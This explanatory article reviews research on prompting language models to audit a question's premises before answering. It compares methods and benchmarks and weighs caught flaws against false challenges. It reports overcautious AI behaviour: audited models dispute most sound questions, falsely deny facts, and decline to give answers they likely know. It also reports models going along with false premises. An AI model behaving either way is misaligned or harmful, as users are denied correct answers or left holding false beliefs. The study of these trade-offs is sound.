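# Checking an AI model's premises before it answers: do audits written in advance work?

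## What a premise audit is and what it has to get right

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, often answer a question even when it rests on a mistake. A premise audit is a set of instructions, written in advance, that is meant to prevent this by making the model examine the premises of its answer before writing it. In most audits, the model lists the assumptions, checks each one, and then replies.

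A premise audit is meant to catch the false assumption in a question like "When did Marie Curie discover uranium?" *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) reports that the search engine Bing answered this question with "1896" in January 2021. Curie did not discover uranium. She measured the radiation that uranium compounds give off, and, according to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), she won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering radium and polonium. Any year is a wrong answer to the question, because giving one accepts that she discovered uranium.

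Najoung Kim and a different group of colleagues later built a dataset from search queries with this kind of problem and called it (QA)², for "question answering with questionable assumptions". Han, Park and Lee (2023) report in *PreWoMe* that the dataset has 32 questions for adapting a method and 570 for evaluating it. Half the questions in each set contain a false assumption.

### Premises, and what can be wrong with them

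A premise is a statement that an answer depends on. A presupposition is a premise that the person asking takes for granted without asserting it. Someone who asks the Curie question presupposes that uranium exists, that Marie Curie discovered it, and that the discovery has a date. Linguists call the words that introduce such assumptions triggers. Kim and colleagues list the common ones, including question words, the definite article, possessives and verbs such as "find out". The trigger in the Curie question is "when", because asking when someone did something assumes that they did it.

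Many real questions are less clear-cut. For *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They define a presupposition more loosely, as a condition that a speaker would normally expect the other party to accept already, whether or not it can be traced to a particular word. For example, someone who asks how martial artists punch cement blocks without breaking a hand presupposes that the blocks are strong (they are not very strong, according to the reply that Yu and colleagues relied on). The researchers concede that it is debatable whether an asker made a given presupposition. They used the forum's most upvoted reply as their guide and sent disagreements between two annotators to a third. In a sample of 50 flawed questions, 22% rested on a false property, as in the cement example, and another 22% on a false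 relationship between facts. Both types tend to be very implicit, so the Curie question is probably easier than many of the questions people really ask.

A flawed premise is one that is false, that contradicts other information given, or that the answer needs but nobody has supplied. For example, the premise that Curie discovered uranium is false. A prompt that gives her birth year as 1867 and her age in 1911 as thirty contradicts itself. A request to calculate how much ore she needed for a gram of radium is missing a premise if it doesn't give the ore's radium content. Weak premises include all of these, as well as claims that are doubtful or poorly supported but that nobody has shown to be false, such as the claim that Curie would have found radium years earlier in a better laboratory.

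Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, define this formally for their benchmark of altered mathematics problems. They write an input as I = (P, Q), where P is a finite set of premises and Q is the query that relies on them. F(P) is the set of inconsistencies, inaccuracies and contradictions in P, and the input is flawed when F(P) is not empty. A model passes if at least one passage in its output identifies a member of F(P) and clearly explains what is wrong with it.

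Most experiments test premises that are flawed in this sense, not merely doubtful ones, probably because only a false premise gives the scorer a definite right response. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) is a partial exception. It uses queries built around about 13,000 claims, a small share of them labeled "mixed" instead of true or false. For the mixed claims, it counts only a neutral response as accurate. Six models from 2025, tested with reasoning on or off, scored between 3.9% and 25.7% on those claims. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, dropped from 25.7% with reasoning off to 7.4% with a little reasoning. None of the models had audit instructions, so these results don't show whether an audit would help.

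The premises discussed so far come from the user, but a model also adds its own. While working out a date for the Curie question, it may write that she received the 1911 prize for discovering uranium. The user never said so, and the answer now depends on it. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In 82% of those uncertain cases, it introduced small errors while assembling evidence, and these carried through to a confident wrong conclusion. An audit that covers only the user's wording cannot catch such errors, because the model makes them after the audit runs.

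Few experiments have addressed this problem. False-premise question sets such as *MultiHoax* (2025), (QA)² and CREPE put the false assumption in the question, and Li and colleagues put their errors in the text the model receives. Nearly all measurements of premise audits therefore concern premises the model was given.

### Why the audit comes before the answer

A language model generates text one word or word fragment at a time, and each one depends on all the text before it, including the instructions, the question, and whatever the model has already written. An audit can therefore affect the answer only if the model writes the audit first, which makes it part of the input to the answer.

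Han and colleagues isolated the effect of a check on the answer that follows it. They had GPT-3.5 answer ambiguous questions and measured how much of the reference answers' wording its replies reproduced. GPT-3.5 scored 44.83 without a check and 39.58 when it first wrote its own. When the researchers gave it a check written by the stronger GPT-4 instead, it scored 50.66.

A bad check can lead a model to reject a true premise and miss the false one. One of their questions is about who won the fight between Muhammad Ali and Michael Dokes. The two boxed a three-round exhibition in April 1977 that ended without a decision, so the false presupposition is that somebody won. GPT-3.5's check treated the fight itself as the false premise, and its answer was that the men had never met in a professional match and there was no winner to report. Without the check, the same model's answer was that Ali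 won by unanimous decision, which is wrong about the result but correct that the two men fought.

"Draft critique" is the reverse order, in which the model writes its answer and then reviews it. With the Curie question, the input to the review would already include "1896". The usual argument for this order is that verifying an answer is easier than producing one.

A reasoning trace is text that some models are trained to produce before the final answer. Unlike an audit, it has no set list of things to examine. A model may spend the whole trace trying to find the right year, for example. If instructed, it can also carry out an audit inside the trace, though the user may never see it. Results from Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that reasoning is a poor substitute for a dedicated check. It raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11%, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge between 26%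 and 42% of false presuppositions.

### Four steps, each of which can fail alone

Kim and colleagues divide the work of handling a bad presupposition into three steps, which are generating it, verifying it and explaining the failure. An audit adds a fourth because it has to end in an answer. The model must list the premise, judge it correctly, report the judgement to the user and change its answer accordingly. On the Curie question, the model can fail at any one of these steps while doing the others properly.

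1. Listing. The model lists "Marie Curie was a scientist" and "uranium is an element", finds both true, reports as much, and gives a year. Every judgement it made was right. The false premise never came up.
2. Judging. The list does include "Marie Curie discovered uranium", and the model marks it true, perhaps with invented or selectively chosen support (confabulated agreement). The report and the answer then follow faithfully from a wrong verdict.
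3. Reporting. The model works out that Curie discovered radium and polonium, decides that the user must have meant radium, and gives the year for radium without mentioning the switch. The user comes away with a date for uranium.
4. Changing the answer. The model tells the user that Curie did not discover uranium and, a sentence later, supplies the year in which she discovered it.

Li and colleagues document an example of the third failure. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, a problem in which Mariah uses a quarter of a skein of yarn, her grandmother uses half a skein, a skein holds 364 yards, and Mariah's share is 182 yards. A quarter of 364 is 91, so the figures conflict. In its reasoning trace, the model returns to the conflict repeatedly and at one point writes that the numbers contradict each other, but it then ignores the fraction. Its final answer is 364 yards, with no hint that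 the question was flawed.

Li and colleagues count a response as a pass if it contains a valid critique, whatever number follows. A high score on their benchmark is therefore good evidence that a model carries out the listing, judging and reporting steps, but it provides little evidence about whether the answer changed.

Kim and colleagues asked five raters to compare responses to 100 questions with failed presuppositions. The raters preferred a response that named the failed presupposition to one that only said the question was unanswerable. They also preferred it to a control response of similar length that gave an irrelevant reason, so length alone does not explain the preference. The panel was small, and the raters came from a crowdsourcing platform inside Google. Still, a bare refusal to answer the Curie question would leave the user believing that Curie discovered uranium.

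### Missed flaws and false challenges

An audit can lead to two kinds of error in the model's answer. The model may fail to dispute a flawed premise, which is a missed flaw, or dispute a sound one, which is a false challenge. For example, a model makes a false challenge if a user asks when Marie Curie discovered radium and it replies that she didn't discover it. This may do as much harm as a missed flaw, because a user who had the facts right now doubts them.

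The catch rate is the share of questions with a flawed premise in which the model disputes that premise. Advocates of an audit will naturally quote it, but it is close to worthless by itself, because a model that objects to every question has a perfect catch rate. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) took 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones from CREPE and put them to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Under an ordinary prompt, the model explicitly disputed none of them. When he added an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it disputed 76% of the false premises, but also 78% of the sound questions. The instruction made the model more willing to object but no better at telling when it should. Llama-3.1-8B, another small model in the experiment, objected to one sound question by wrongly claiming that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Wagner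 grants that larger models may assess themselves better, so the 78% should not be assumed to apply to current frontier systems, but a model of any size can achieve a high catch rate by objecting indiscriminately.

Any fair test therefore has to score sound questions too. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, use two matching scales from 1 to 5. On a flawed question, a response scores 1 if it ignores or reinforces the false claim and 5 if it clearly identifies the claim and explains the error. On a sound question, it scores 1 if it alleges a false premise and 5 if it simply answers. As worded, the scale for sound questions measures only whether the response avoids false objections, so a direct reply with the wrong date for radium could still earn a 5.

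How much the two errors matter in practice depends on the base rate, the share of real questions that rest on a flawed premise. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found that about 13% had flawed premises. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%. The researchers expect higher rates in fields such as medicine and law, where lay users know less.

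Suppose, though, that 13% is right and that Wagner's rates for Qwen2.5-7B apply to such questions. Out of 1,000 questions, 130 would be flawed and 870 sound. The model would raise about 99 justified objections and about 679 false challenges. Roughly 13% of its objections would be correct, which is the same as the base rate, so a user would learn nothing from an objection.

Even a much better audit could raise mostly wrong objections if few questions are flawed. If the catch rate stayed at 76% and false challenges fell to 20% of sound questions, 79% of objections would be justified on a dataset like (QA)², where half the questions are flawed. If only 13% of questions were flawed, 36% of objections would be justified.

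## Writing the audit: list the assumptions, check each one, then answer

The simplest audit is a short instruction that the model reads along with the question. Wang and colleagues tested one called Self-Dual-Critique. The model first looks for errors in the question. If it finds any, it points them out and rejects the question. Otherwise it answers as usual. This takes little extra computation because the model does everything in one reply. However, the instruction doesn't require the model to list the question's assumptions. A model could read the Curie question, decide that nothing is wrong and give a year without writing down the premise that Curie discovered uranium.

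Other audits check the assumptions in a separate request to the model. In FP Identification, a method from Wang and colleagues, the model first answers only "Yes" or "No" to whether the question contains false assumptions. After a "No", an ordinary prompt produces the answer, while after a "Yes", a different prompt states that the question contains at least one false assumption and asks for an explanation. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025) uses a similar yes-or-no prompt but also gives the model facts from a knowledge graph, a database of statements in the form subject, relation, object.

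A one-word verdict is easy for software to act on, but it includes no reason. Suppose the first call wrongly returns "Yes" for "When did Marie Curie discover radium?" The next call's prompt says the question contains a mistake and doesn't let the model answer normally, so the model will probably invent a mistake to explain.

### Splitting the question into presuppositions

The case for listing premises one by one rests on an observation in *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023). Language models of the time could recognise that "the sun has eyes" is false, yet they failed on questions that presuppose it, such as "How many eyes does the sun have?" A list turns each presupposition into a plain statement, which the model is more likely to judge correctly.

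Han and colleagues' method, PreWoMe, does this in three calls to the model. In the first call, the model lists the question's presuppositions, guided by six worked examples. The researchers then add one presupposition to every list: "There is a clear and single answer to the question". If that presupposition is false, the question is ambiguous, so the same procedure covers both ambiguity and false presuppositions. In the second call, the model reads the list and writes "feedback", which states whether any presupposition is false, and an "action", which is an instruction for answering. In the third call, it answers using the question, the feedback and the action.

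For the Curie question, a successful run would list the assumptions that uranium exists and that Marie Curie discovered it. The feedback would mark the second as false, and the action would be to correct it and answer accordingly.

Han and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered. They scored GPT-4's answers to the flawed questions in (QA)² by word overlap with reference answers. GPT-4 scored 24.77 with no audit and 30.04 with the full PreWoMe procedure. It scored 24.67 when it wrote feedback and an action without first listing presuppositions, and 25.35 when it listed presuppositions but wrote no feedback or action. Neither half of the audit improved the score much alone, though word overlap is a crude measure of whether an answer corrects a mistake.

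Han and colleagues checked 395 presuppositions that GPT-4 had extracted from 150 questions and found that the questions actually assumed 391 of them. But in its feedback, GPT-4 reported a false presupposition in only 74.4% of the flawed questions. Judging the presuppositions was therefore probably harder than listing them, although the check did not count presuppositions that GPT-4 had missed.

An audit can also go wrong if the model starts answering too early. When Han and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 who played Zordon in the original Power Rangers, it named the actor David J. Fielding in the audit's "action", which should have been an instruction, and repeated that answer in the final call. Without the audit, GPT-3.5 had named both Fielding and Robert L. Manahan, who is also in the reference answer.

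Wang and Blanco (2025), in *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, examined the shortcut of turning the question into a statement and checking only that. In samples of 200 questions from each of three datasets, GPT-4 converted between 89% and 98% correctly. But the statement can be true even when the question rests on a false assumption. For example, "How can we see the moon in the middle of the day?" becomes the true statement that the moon is visible in the middle of the day. This statement leaves out the question's false assumption that people should expect to see the moon only at night.

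They therefore had GPT-4o break each question into "atomic assumptions", which are single claims, explicit or implicit, that the asker believes. It produced 4.7 per question on average. A model then judges each one, and the question passes only if all of them are true. If Lᵢ is 1 when assumption i is true and 0 when it is false, the verdict on the question is

L = L₁ ∧ L₂ ∧ … ∧ Lₙ

where ∧ means "and".

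Wang and Blanco compared this with asking directly whether the question contained a false assumption. They tested three models on three datasets and gave the models no outside evidence. Splitting the question did better in eight of the nine combinations. GPT-4o's accuracy on FalseQA, a set of questions that crowdworkers made up, rose from 73.77% to 82.88%. The exception was GPT-4o on (QA)², where accuracy fell from 72.32% to 71.39%. Because these scores combine flawed and sound questions, they don't show whether the gains came from catching more flaws or from wrongly challenging fewer sound questions.

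Wang and colleagues later tested a version of this method called Question to Statement. The model rewrites the question as a statement, extracts assumptions from the statement, and labels each one "true" or "false". Software then fills in a fixed template with an instruction for the model to correct any assumption labeled "false", or to answer directly if there are none.

Two details may put this version at a disadvantage. It extracts assumptions from the statement, although Wang and Blanco found that extracting them from the question worked better. It also has the model write its own background passage when there is no external evidence. When Wang and Blanco tried self-written evidence with a simpler yes-or-no check, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on (QA)² from 72.32% to 67.03%.

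### Fixed questions and checklists built from errors

A writer can give the model the same test questions every time instead of listing the premises of each question from scratch. *Critical-Questions-of-Thought* (Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons, 2024) takes its test questions from argumentation theory, the study of how people support and attack claims. It relies on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of an argument, in which data support a claim and a "warrant" explains why they support it.

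Their eight questions are about the model's plan for an answer. Two are directly about the plan's premises: whether they are clearly defined and whether evidence or accepted facts support them. Four are about the logic, such as whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The other two are whether the reasoning agrees with established knowledge and whether the conclusion is plausible.

The model first writes a plan without answering, then applies the eight questions to it. If at least seven results are positive, the model follows the plan and answers. If not, it starts again with a new plan. After five failed rounds, the pass mark drops to five, and after ten rounds the model uses its latest plan regardless of the results.

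This pass mark suits a premise audit poorly. On the Curie question, the model might find that no accepted fact supports the premise that Curie discovered uranium, but the plan would still pass if it got positive results on the other seven of the eight audit questions. A single false premise is enough to ruin an answer, so an audit that counts positive results must also require one on certain questions.

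Castagna and colleagues tested the procedure on 40 reasoning and mathematics questions with five models from 2024. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, from 1 to 10. Average scores were 0.10 to 0.90 points higher than for the models' ordinary answers. Each average covered only 20 questions, so a gain of 0.10 amounts to two extra points in total. The researchers also tried the plan without the critical questions on two of the models. The plan alone produced about 20% to 70% of the gain, depending on the model and subject. The critical questions seem to have helped, but the sample is too small to say by how much.

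A fixed set of questions is also very general. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) describes a project to produce critical questions for particular arguments, in which reviewers discarded any question that would fit any argument. All eight of Castagna and colleagues' questions would fail that test. A specific question, such as "Did Curie discover uranium, or did she study it?", directs the model to the premise that matters, but someone has to think of it.

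As a compromise, *TRACE* (2026) draws on a catalogue by Walton, Reed and Macagno of about sixty common patterns of argument, each with critical questions about where that pattern tends to fail. For an argument from expert opinion, for example, one question is whether the source is credible. These questions are more precise than those in a universal list, but the evaluator must first recognise which pattern an argument follows.

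A writer can also build the checklist from mistakes that the model has actually made. Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026), in *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, automated this in four steps:

1. They ran a model five times on a set of problems with known answers and kept the reasoning behind every wrong answer.
2. A stronger model found the earliest mistake in each case and sorted the mistakes into categories.
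3. They dropped any category that came from only one problem and kept the ten most frequent of the rest.
4. The stronger model wrote guidance for each category, including advice, a wrong example and a correct one, and they appended this to the original prompt.

On separate test problems from six benchmarks, GPT-4.1-mini's average accuracy rose from 66.12% to 69.08%. The largest gain, from 75.09% to 81.34%, was on FOLIO, where the model decides whether a conclusion follows from given premises.

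When Singh and colleagues cut the guidance for each category to one or two sentences, average accuracy on two of the benchmarks fell from 66.63% to 64.41%, the largest drop among the three changes they tried. They measured this on the same problems they had used to build the checklist, so the drop could be smaller on new problems.

These checklists cover reasoning errors in general, such as slips in algebra or patterns inferred from too few cases. To build one for premises, a writer would need questions on which the model accepted a flawed premise, and should also include questions whose sound premises it wrongly disputed. A checklist drawn from missed flaws alone would give the model only more reasons to object.

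### Audit-of-Understanding, step by step

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2025), in *Audit-of-Understanding*, give an unusually complete account of an audit, with the wording of its prompts, a mathematical analysis and experiments. They designed it for mathematical reasoning, and it has three prompts:

1. Listing. The model lists the smallest set of assumptions, facts or subgoals that it needs for a solution, numbered G1, G2 and so on. It leaves out trivial, vague and redundant items, and it must not solve the problem yet.
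2. Auditing. The model labels each item SUPPORTED or MISSING and gives a short reason. An item is supported only if the question states it or clearly implies it. The model has to be strict, and it may not use outside knowledge.
3. Answering. The model answers from the SUPPORTED items only and cites them by number. If an essential item is MISSING, it gives a conditional answer or explains why an exact one is impossible.

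The ban on solving during the first step should help prevent the kind of early answer that GPT-3.5 gave to the Zordon question.

The procedure works well when a premise is missing. Suppose a user asks how much ore Curie needed to get a gram of radium. The model might list the target of one gram as G1 and the radium content of the ore as G2. It would mark G1 SUPPORTED because it is in the question, and G2 MISSING because it isn't. The model would then reply that the amount of ore is one gram divided by the radium content, and that it can't give a figure without knowing that content.

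The same procedure cannot expose the false premise in "When did Marie Curie discover uranium?" The model might list "Marie Curie discovered uranium" as G1 and "the date of the discovery" as G2. The procedure allows it to judge G1 only by the question's text, which clearly implies G1, so the model labels it SUPPORTED. The date isn't in the question, so the model labels G2 MISSING. It would then reply that the date of Curie's discovery of uranium can't be determined, and the user would go on believing that she discovered it.

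If the user had asked about radium instead, the labels would be the same, and the model would decline to give the date even though it probably has that information. A stricter model might mark G1 as MISSING because the question assumes G1 without stating it, but it would have to do the same for radium. A check confined to the question's text can't distinguish the two questions. In practice, the audit might work because the model breaks the rule and uses its information about Curie.

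The audit can also miss contradictions. In the yarn problem from Li and colleagues, the conflicting figures are all in the question, so a model that checks them one at a time can label every one SUPPORTED. To catch contradictions, the audit also needs an instruction to compare the premises with each other.

### The guarantee and why it is weak

Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that, with a perfect checker, an audited answer never depends on an unsupported premise. Let G be the set of listed premises, G⁺ the ones that the checker accepts and G⁻ the ones that it rejects. A group of premises is sufficient if, once their values are fixed, changing the other premises makes no difference to the probability of any answer. Let D be the set of premises that belong to every sufficient group from which nothing can be removed. These are the premises that the answer can't do without. The theorem states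 that

D ⊆ G⁺ and D ∩ G⁻ = ∅

In other words, the checker accepted every indispensable premise and rejected none. The researchers define a hallucination as an answer whose D contains at least one member of G⁻, so under perfect checking the probability of a hallucination is zero.

This follows almost by definition, because Abdaljalil and colleagues define the audited answer as one computed from the question and G⁺ alone, and an answer computed without a premise cannot depend on it. The perfect checker is needed only so that "accepted" means the same as "really supported".

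A real language model doesn't compute its answer this way. The third prompt contains the whole labelled list, including the MISSING items, and only the instruction stops the model from using them. The theorem also covers only premises on the list. If the model never lists the premise that Curie discovered uranium, that premise is in neither G⁺ nor G⁻, and an answer that relies on it doesn't count as a hallucination. The researchers also point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

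### What an imperfect checker can cost

The researchers also derive a limit on the harm that a fallible checker can do. They measure an answer's error as a loss between 0 and 1. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is simply the error rate. In slightly simplified notation, their result is

R(audit) − R(ideal) ≤ Σ βᵢuᵢsᵢ + Σ αᵢpᵢΔᵢ

R(audit) is the average loss with the real checker, and R(ideal) is the average loss of the best possible answer with a perfect one. Each sum runs over the listed premises. The terms in the first sum describe bad premises that get through:

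- uᵢ is the probability that premise i is unsupported.
- βᵢ is the probability that the checker accepts it when it is unsupported.
- sᵢ is the probability that the answer then relies on it.

The terms in the second sum describe good premises that the checker throws out:

- pᵢ is the probability that the ideal answer would rely on premise i.
- αᵢ is the probability that the checker rejects it when it is supported.
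- Δᵢ is the most that the loss can rise because the premise is unavailable.

Suppose an audit has five premises, with invented but plausible values. Each premise has a 10% chance of being unsupported, the checker accepts 20% of unsupported premises, and the answer relies on half of the unsupported premises the checker accepts. Each premise then adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the first sum, for a total of 0.05. Suppose also that the ideal answer relies on each premise 80% of the time, the checker rejects 10% of supported premises, and losing a supported premise raises the loss by at most 0.5. Each premise then adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04 to the second sum, for a total of 0.20. The fallible checker can therefore add at most 25 percentage points to the error rate.

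A stricter checker might accept only 10% of unsupported premises but reject 20% of supported ones. The first sum then falls to 0.025 and the second rises to 0.40, which raises the limit to 42.5 points. With these values, most of the possible harm comes from rejecting supported premises, because they are far more common than unsupported ones. The instruction to be "strict and conservative" could therefore make answers worse. The earlier example's 10% rejection rate for supported premises is also optimistic, since Wang and colleagues measured much higher rates.

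The formula gives only an upper bound. The researchers acknowledge that it can count the same harm more than once when the checker rejects several premises together, so the actual harm may be much lower. A writer using it would also have to measure α and β for the model in question. Abdaljalil and colleagues' experiments measure the accuracy of final answers, not these rates.

### Results on arithmetic problems

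Abdaljalil and colleagues tested the audit on three small models, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Phi-3.5 Mini, using mathematical word problems from GSM8K, MultiArith and SVAMP. They compared it with three other methods. In greedy chain of thought, the model reasons step by step and always picks the most likely next word. In Self-Consistency, it reasons through the problem 20 times and returns the most common answer. In CoT-Decoding, the model isn't told to reason, and the researchers look for reasoning among its alternative continuations.

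The abstract reports gains of up to 30 points on GSM8K and 45 on MultiArith, and of 20 to 28 on SVAMP, but these figures depend heavily on the baseline. With the audit, Mistral-7B solved 48% of GSM8K, 64% of MultiArith and 74% of SVAMP, only 4 to 8 points more than with greedy chain of thought. The 45-point gain on MultiArith was over Self-Consistency.

If the audit scored 64% on MultiArith and led Self-Consistency by 45 points, then Self-Consistency scored about 19%, while greedy chain of thought with the same model scored between 56% and 60%. That is strange, because taking the most common of several answers usually improves accuracy, as Abdaljalil and colleagues note when they review earlier work. They probably ran or scored that baseline incorrectly. The gain of 4 to 8 points over greedy chain of thought is a much better guide to what the audit adds.

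Some of the other results are also hard to interpret. DeepSeek-7B reached 90% on GSM8K but only 52% on MultiArith, although MultiArith problems are generally easier. On Phi-3.5 Mini, the strongest of the three models, the gains were marginal. None of the three baselines has the model list its assumptions without auditing them, so even the smaller gain could come from listing the assumptions or from writing more text before answering.

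The researchers did not plant flawed premises in any of these problems. The problems are supposed to be sound and solvable, and the score is the share of correct final answers, so the experiments do not show how often an audit catches a flawed premise. They do suggest that an audit need not make answers worse when the text of the problem contains everything the model needs. A ban on outside knowledge also does the least harm on such problems.

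### How many assumptions to list

The lists in PreWoMe averaged about 2.6 presuppositions per question in the sample that Han and colleagues checked, and Wang and Blanco's averaged 4.7. These averages don't show how long a list should be. Wang and Blanco could measure how many of the listed assumptions were right but not how many were missing, because nobody can say what a complete list would contain.

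If the model challenges a question whenever one assumption fails its check, longer lists will lead it to challenge more sound questions. Suppose every assumption is true and the model wrongly rejects each one 5% of the time, independently of the others. It would challenge about 10% of sound questions with two assumptions, 23% with five, and 40% with ten.

Short lists are risky because the flawed premise may be the one left out. Yu and colleagues include very implicit presuppositions because, they argue, the person would not have asked the question without them. The same test can help decide what to list. Nobody would ask how we can see the moon by day unless they expected not to see it, so that expectation belongs on the list. Han and colleagues similarly prompt the model to consider the intention behind the question when listing assumptions. Adding obvious facts such as "the moon exists"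 only gives the model more chances to challenge a premise that is true.

The best length for a checklist of common errors seems to vary with the task. Singh and colleagues found that, on competition mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini did best with ten categories of error and no better with three than with none. On FOLIO, it did as well with five categories as with ten.

### Whether to allow outside knowledge

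Whether the audit should allow outside knowledge depends on where the facts are supposed to come from. For a self-contained mathematics problem, or a question about what a contract provides, they should come from the text, and a ban on outside knowledge stops the model from filling gaps with guesses. For a question about the world, such as the Curie question, the audit must allow outside knowledge, either from the model's memory or from retrieved documents.

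Many requests involve both what a text states and what is true. For example, someone might paste in a biography of Curie and ask for a timeline. An audit for such requests should keep "stated in the text" separate from "true", so that the model can report both that a claim appears in the biography and that it is wrong.

The labels the model can choose from also matter. Wang and colleagues' fact-checking prompt requires the model to answer only "true" or "false", with no option for "unknown". The researchers conclude that their checkers often rejected presuppositions because they couldn't verify them. An obvious remedy is to add a third label for premises the model can neither confirm nor refute, and to instruct it not to dispute those. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, so its benefit is unproven.

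### What to do when a premise fails

The procedures differ most in what happens after the check finds a problem:

| Procedure | What the model does when a premise fails |
|---|---|
| Self-Dual-Critique | Rejects the question and points out the error |
| FP Identification | Explains which assumption is false |
| PreWoMe | Corrects the presupposition and answers on the corrected basis |
| Audit-of-Understanding | Gives a conditional answer or explains why no exact answer is possible |
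| Castagna and colleagues' critical questions | Writes a new plan if too many results are negative, and answers anyway after ten rounds |

A conditional answer works well when a premise is missing. In the ore example, it gives the user a formula and identifies the figure to look up. It is a poor response to a false premise, because "if Curie discovered uranium, the date is unknown" does not correct the mistake.

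When a question has a false premise, correcting the premise and then answering is usually more helpful than rejecting the question, but the instruction has to be precise. For the Curie question, "Respond based on the corrected assumption" could lead the model either to explain who discovered uranium or to give the date when Curie discovered radium. An audit should require the model to state the correction first and then make clear which question it is answering.

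Sometimes the model can only guess at what is missing. Abdaljalil and colleagues give a rule for when it should decline to answer. They assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and a fixed penalty λ, between 0 and 1, to declining. The model should decline whenever its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − λ or less. If the penalty for declining is 0.3, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 70% sure. The rule's reliability depends on how accurately the model estimates its own certainty.

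## What a premise check gains on flawed questions and loses on sound ones

Language models dispute flawed premises far more often when someone tells them to look for flaws. The clearest measurement comes from the Premise Critique Bench, the collection of altered mathematics problems that Li and colleagues built. They took 1,200 problems, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics, and prepared three versions of each: the sound original, a version with a planted error, and the same flawed version with an added instruction to check the premises for errors. The planted errors are of four kinds:

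- Contradictory premise. A new statement conflicts with one already in the problem. In one example, a library has 50 books, of which half are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish. Another sentence then says that 20% are in German.
- Contradictory inference. The researchers work out something that follows from several premises, change it, and put it back into the problem. In the library example, this could be a statement that the English and German books together number 35, when half plus 10% of 50 is 30.
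- Flawed solution. The problem is sound, but the model also receives a partial solution that contains a mistake, and has to finish it.
- Irrelevant query. The model receives a sound problem and a faulty worked solution, followed by a new question on the same topic that isn't about the mistake.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used OpenAI's o3-mini to judge the responses. The models disputed between 4.0% and 40.5% of the planted errors without the instruction, and between 53.5% and 77.9% with it. The average rose from about 26% to about 66%, and every model gained at least 26 percentage points.

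OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini gained the most, rising from 4.0% to 74.2%. It could evidently find most of the errors, but it almost never reported one unless told to look for them. Even with the instruction, the best model left 22% of the errors undisputed. Models detected direct contradictions more easily than complex errors or mistakes in a procedure.

The instruction also shortened most reasoning models' replies to flawed problems. On the easiest set, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 2,590 tokens (words or word fragments) for a flawed problem without the instruction and 1,014 with it. It wrote 956 for a sound problem. Seven of the eight reasoning models wrote less when told to check, probably because they spent less time trying to reconcile contradictory figures, as DeepSeek-R1 had done with the yarn. The seven models without reasoning all wrote more, by 3% to 74%.

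A warning can also help with medical questions. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, gave models 300 simulated clinical cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, sign or condition. Examples include a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*. The researchers counted any elaboration on the invented detail as a failure.

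On average, the six models failed in 66% of cases with an ordinary prompt and 44% with a prompt designed to prevent the error. For GPT-4o, the best of them, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made no significant difference.

Omar and colleagues' measure is more lenient than a catch rate because it counts a failure only when a model elaborates on the made-up detail. A model that discusses the rest of the case without mentioning the invented test, "serum neurostatin", doesn't fail, but the doctor who asked may go on believing that the test exists.

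### Newer models and plain nonsense

Some newer models object to bad questions without much prompting. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench tests models with nonsensical questions that use real technical terms in a plausible structure. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted such questions at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025.

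The second version has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, reports results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Three models judge each response, and the score is the share of questions that the tested model clearly rejects as incoherent. Scores range from 2% to 91%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scored 78%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored 48%. Gemini 3 Pro's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 37%.

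A model that already rejects 91% of these flawed questions has little to gain from an audit, while GPT-5.4 could gain much more. Letting the model reason for longer was not a reliable substitute, and it lowered the score in several model families. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to work on an answer without scrutinizing the question any further.

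The ranking depends partly on what counts as success. If a model points out a problem but still engages with the question, the judges record only partial recognition. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an analysis of 8,000 responses, criticises the test for mixing the ability to detect nonsense with a blunt style of reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also one of the three judges, with one model from OpenAI and one from Google. The gap between 91% and 48% is probably too large for either problem to explain fully, but smaller gaps may be weak evidence of differences in detection.

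None of these experiments shows how a premise check affects sound questions. Li and colleagues never paired the instruction with a sound problem. Each of Omar and colleagues' cases contains a fabrication, and every BullshitBench question is nonsense. Some of the same medical researchers later gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts, but all of the prompts contained misinformation too, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*.

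### The same methods on sound questions

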